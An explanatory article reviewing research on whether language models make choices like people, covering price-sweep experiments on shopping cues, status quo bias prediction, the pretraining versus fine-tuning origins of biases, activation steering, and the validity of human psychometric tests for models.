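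Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that a match between a model and people is evidence for a shared mechanism only if the theory predicts something its rivals don't and the model matches people on that particular contrast, not just on average. Researchers also have to state which output of the model corresponds to which human measure. A slow human response might correspond to a long reasoning trace or to an answer to which the model assigned a low probability, and the model may match people under one of these assumptions but not the other. The match should also extend to related tasks. Even then, a match in a single model shows only that such a system can produce the behaviour. To find out which parts of the model are necessary for it, researchers have to compare models that differ in their design or training.

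### Two causes of the same shift

Economists often describe a choice between products by giving each one a value,

*u* = α_Q·*q* − α_P·*p*,

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, and the two weights say how much each counts. Suppose a premium product is 2 units better than a standard one and costs 2 units more, and that the log-odds of choosing it equal the difference in value. (These numbers are invented.) With both weights at 1, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, so the choice is 50-50.

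Suppose the prompt now adds that the buyer deserves a treat. This might change the weights to 1.25 for quality and 0.75 for price, which makes the difference 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Or it might leave the weights alone and add a constant 1 to the log-odds, as a general pull towards anything that looks premium. The premium share rises to 73% either way, so repeated runs at these prices can't distinguish the two explanations.

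Doubling the price gap to 4 separates them:

| Premium share | No treat mentioned | Treat changes the weights | Treat adds a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price gap of 2 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Price gap of 4 | 12% | 38% | 27% |

If the weights have changed, each extra unit of price lowers the log-odds by only 0.75 instead of 1, so the premium product keeps more of its buyers as its price rises. An experimenter can therefore tell the mechanisms apart by asking the same question at many prices, known as a price sweep.

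### Treats and staples

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used sweeps like this to test whether models follow a theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. According to the theory, shoppers first categorise a purchase by recalling similar situations, so jam may seem like a treat in an organic farm shop and like a staple in a convenience store. They then focus more on quality if it seems like a treat and more on price if it seems like a staple. The theory therefore predicts that the weights shoppers give quality and price will change, as well as their choices.

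Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and GPT-5.4 scored their quality without seeing the prices. Pairing neighbouring versions in both orders gave 800 questions. Each question began with a neutral statement of need or with one of ten cues, which came in pairs:

| | Pleasure cue | Practical cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for shopping | Curious, considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
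| Shop | Curated page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Regular bank account |
| Justification | A "reasonable treat" after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | What the product would be like to use | Completing the purchase and comparing tradeoffs |

The full set has about 140,000 trials per model, including the sweeps of price and quality. The experiments included twelve models, but the results on price and quality sensitivity cover only ten because probabilities weren't available for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

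All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. The justification cues had the largest effect. Describing the purchase as a reasonable treat raised the premium share by 248% relative to calling it an ordinary purchase, while the payment cues made a difference of only 36%. Most of the gap came from the practical cues, which made models less likely to choose a premium product they would often have chosen without a cue.

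The weights mostly didn't change as the theory predicts. The pleasure cue made choices both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted, in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue pair. It did the reverse on both counts in 12% and matched the prediction on only one count in the remaining 62%. If every shift had a random direction, about 25% would match on both counts, so the 26% gives the theory little support. The shop cues matched on both counts most often, in six of the ten models, and the reasons for shopping matched on both in none.

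Every model chose the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality rose, so erratic answers don't explain the shifts in the models' choices. Doubling the product's relative price lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised that share by 44 points.

The 26% may still understate the fit. As Sun and colleagues formulate it, the theory predicts a rise in the ratio of the quality weight to the price weight. That ratio can rise even when both weights fall, for example if the quality weight falls from 1 to 0.9 and the price weight from 1 to 0.6. The ratio rose in 26% to 88% of the combinations, depending on how many of the mixed cases are like this. No people answered these questions to provide a baseline, so the human predictions come from the theory and from earlier studies with other materials.

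### Where the theory did fit

The models did better on the theory's other step, categorising the purchase. Sun and colleagues tested this with seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

In one test, eight shopping messages about other products, with no choices shown, came before a neutral question. Changing the messages from all practical to all pleasure-related raised the share of premium choices from 49% to 74%. In another test, the cues had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. The cues also shifted the log-odds most when the model was undecided without them.

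The result for undecided models is the most informative of these, because a constant added to the log-odds would have the same effect on every question. The dish-soap result is weaker evidence because it uses choice shares, so a floor or ceiling effect could produce it whatever the mechanism.

So the data fit neither a simple change of weights nor a constant. The models may instead be inferring what the user wants, an explanation Sun and colleagues raise briefly. Each prompt ends by asking which option "I" should choose, so the model is advising someone, and a user who doesn't want to overpay has practically stated a preference. Eight messages about treats are also evidence of the user's tastes, which should matter most when nothing else settles the choice. The payment cues had the smallest effect, and they also reveal the least about taste, since the user keeps any unspent money in both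 versions.

Bordalo and colleagues attribute human context effects partly to limited attention. If models had the same limits, larger models and those that reason should be less affected by the cues. The two larger Qwen models were less affected than the two smaller ones, but the cues affected Gemma 27B about three times as much as Gemma 4B. Reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two.

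### Predicting a bias and having one

A model can predict how people choose without choosing that way itself, just as a travel agent can predict that most customers will keep a preselected hotel and still change the one preselected for their own trip. When researchers prompt a model to answer as a participant, a human-like answer may therefore be a prediction of what people would choose.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make one of three decisions. One decision was between jobs at two colleges, and some participants read that they already worked at one of them. After a simple conversation, 70% chose College A if they already worked there, compared with 53% if they worked at College B. This preference for the current situation is called status quo bias. The researchers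 then gave GPT models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to decide as that person.

GPT-4.1 predicted individual decisions best, with a precision of up to 0.685, which is roughly the share of predictions that were right. According to the published counts, always naming the more popular answer in each condition would have been right 70% of the time. Replacing the participants' replies with random text hardly lowered the models' scores. The models had learned what people tend to do in such a situation, but could predict little about what a particular person would do. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a companion study with 1,648 participants, found that the conversation did improve individual predictions in several decisions, so the result may depend on the task.

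The smaller study also reports that, unless told to act biased, GPT-4.1 reproduced the group's biases exactly, with a status quo effect in two decisions and none in the third, about investments. This result is doubtful. The published counts show a large status quo effect in the investment decision, where 74% of people chose the moderate-risk company if they already held it and only 22% did if they held the high-risk one. The reported effect sizes instead match a comparison between the share who kept the moderate-risk company (74%) and the share who kept the high-risk one (78%). On that measure, an agent that always kept what it had would score zero, while one that always chose College A would score the maximum. If Pilli and Nallur scored the agents the same way, the group-level match is weak evidence about status quo bias in either people or models.

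A cleaner test would ask the same model, in separate conversations, which job it recommends and which job most people would take. If changing which job is the current one shifts only the prediction, the model predicts the bias in people without showing it in its own recommendation. If both answers shift, the bias also affects the model's recommendation.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a vast collection. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set, often of instructions and good responses. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) did not establish which stage produces the biases seen in finished models.

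In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. If the instruction data determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases.

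Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Pretraining therefore explains more than instruction data does, but 0.104 is still low, and the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could account for some of the difference. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in size, but all these models are small and several years old.

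This seems to contradict Cheung and colleagues, who found a yes-no bias and an omission bias in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without chatbot training. The two findings can both be true if fine-tuning brings out a bias whose direction depends largely on pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues' results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, suggest this. On one measure, both of their models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and the bias kept the same direction in most models when the researchers swapped the instruction data.

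If models learn these tendencies from text written by people, that would explain much of the resemblance. But a model could learn which choices people make without learning to weigh options as they do.

### Changing the model from the inside

In a behavioural experiment, researchers change the prompt and record the answer. With an open model, they can also change the computation that produces the answer. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for each of two kinds of prompt, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that separates them. They can then push the activations along that direction while the model is answering, a method called steering.

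*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested language models for the realization effect. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after they have settled the loss. The models also responded to this difference, but unlike people, they raised their bets after larger settled losses.

Walsh and Barkett found a direction inside Gemma 3 4B that separated paper outcomes from settled ones, even in prompts written by a different model. But steering along this direction didn't change the median bet at any strength they tried. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, a push towards "settled" raised the average bet by about 7 francs, and an equal push towards "paper" raised it by about 12. If this direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. So researchers can find information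 inside a model that doesn't determine its choice.

However, the result doesn't show that Gemma's bets are unaffected by whether a loss is settled. When the model simply had to identify which kind of outcome a prompt described, steering along a closely related direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. The steering may have failed to change how the model interpreted the situation, in which case there was no reason to expect its bets to change.

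Steering had a larger effect in Huang and colleagues' CogBias study, where it reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. But steering in random directions reduced it almost as much, and the learned directions were only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing a particular cause of bias. In Qwen, steering against biases of judgement also lowered scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 points.

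Reading a model's activations can also mislead. An early version of the CogBias classifier distinguished "biased" from "unbiased" prompts more than 99% of the time, but it had learned to detect a debiasing instruction that appeared in only one kind of prompt. Results also differ between models. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that steering reduced one type of response linked to framing in several models, particularly Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but had little or no effect on others.

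A well-designed intervention can provide evidence that choices alone can't. Suppose researchers think they have found where a shopping model represents the importance of price. If they are right, pushing those activations one way should make the model's choices less sensitive to price in a price sweep, and pushing them the other way should have the opposite effect. A random push of the same size should do neither, and the targeted pushes should leave the model's other abilities intact. Together, these results would be strong evidence of how the model produces its choices. Showing that people choose the same way would also require human evidence about the same step, such as eye-tracking data on how long shoppers look at prices.

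### Should human experiments transfer to models at all?

The best reason to expect a shared structure is that models learned from an enormous record of human choices and the reasons people gave for them. They may have picked up general patterns behind those choices, not just the results of famous studies. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that models compare numbers somewhat as people do, for example with more difficulty when the numbers are close together. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of those experiments were unpublished, so the model can't simply have memorised their results.

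Predicting people's choices accurately is good evidence that a model contains useful knowledge about people, and that may be enough for someone who only wants forecasts. It is weaker evidence about how the model itself decides. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examined Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. General-purpose models with fairly simple prompting and retrieval predicted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Several kinds of model also resembled human brain-scan data to a similar degree. When quite different systems match the data about equally well, we can't infer from the fit which of them, if any, works like a person.

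Linguists are having a similar debate. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to a critic, Resnik, who compares language models to boxes built by aliens and asks why their mechanisms should correspond to ours. The paper accepts the analogy but presents it as a reason to work out how to compare such different systems.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to applying human tests to models. Psychologists choose and score the items of a personality test using data from people, so a model's score may not measure the same thing as a person's. Similarly, a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

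Comparing two groups on a test requires measurement invariance, which is a different idea from the invariance of choices. It means that

*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*),

where *X* is the answer, ξ is the trait and *g* is the group. In other words, members of any group who have the same level of the trait should give the same distribution of answers. Without this, similar scores can mislead. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item on a personality test. If half the items are reverse-scored, those count as 2 and the average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look quite human without having responded to a single question.

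Researchers can check whether a test works on models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a valid test must measure what it claims to and should produce results that carry over to real-world settings. Sühr and colleagues report that human tests of sexism, racism and morality failed when other researchers compared models' scores with how those models behaved on related tasks.

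A choice experiment can avoid much of this objection because it only has to measure whether preselecting a hotel changes which one the travel assistant books, not a trait. The objection applies when someone attributes such a shift to loss aversion and expects the model to show the other effects of loss aversion. One of those effects in people is the endowment effect, which Tak and colleagues found to be reversed in Qwen3-4B. Loss aversion would therefore be a poor explanation even if that model kept every preselected option.

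Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop measures for models instead of borrowing human ones. They point out that studying models has an advantage, because an experimenter can change the order of the answers or the training data and test again. For shopping agents, one measure could be how strongly a model treats a cue as a statement of the user's wishes. Researchers could calculate it from one set of products and cues, then check whether it predicts what the same agent buys in a different shop.
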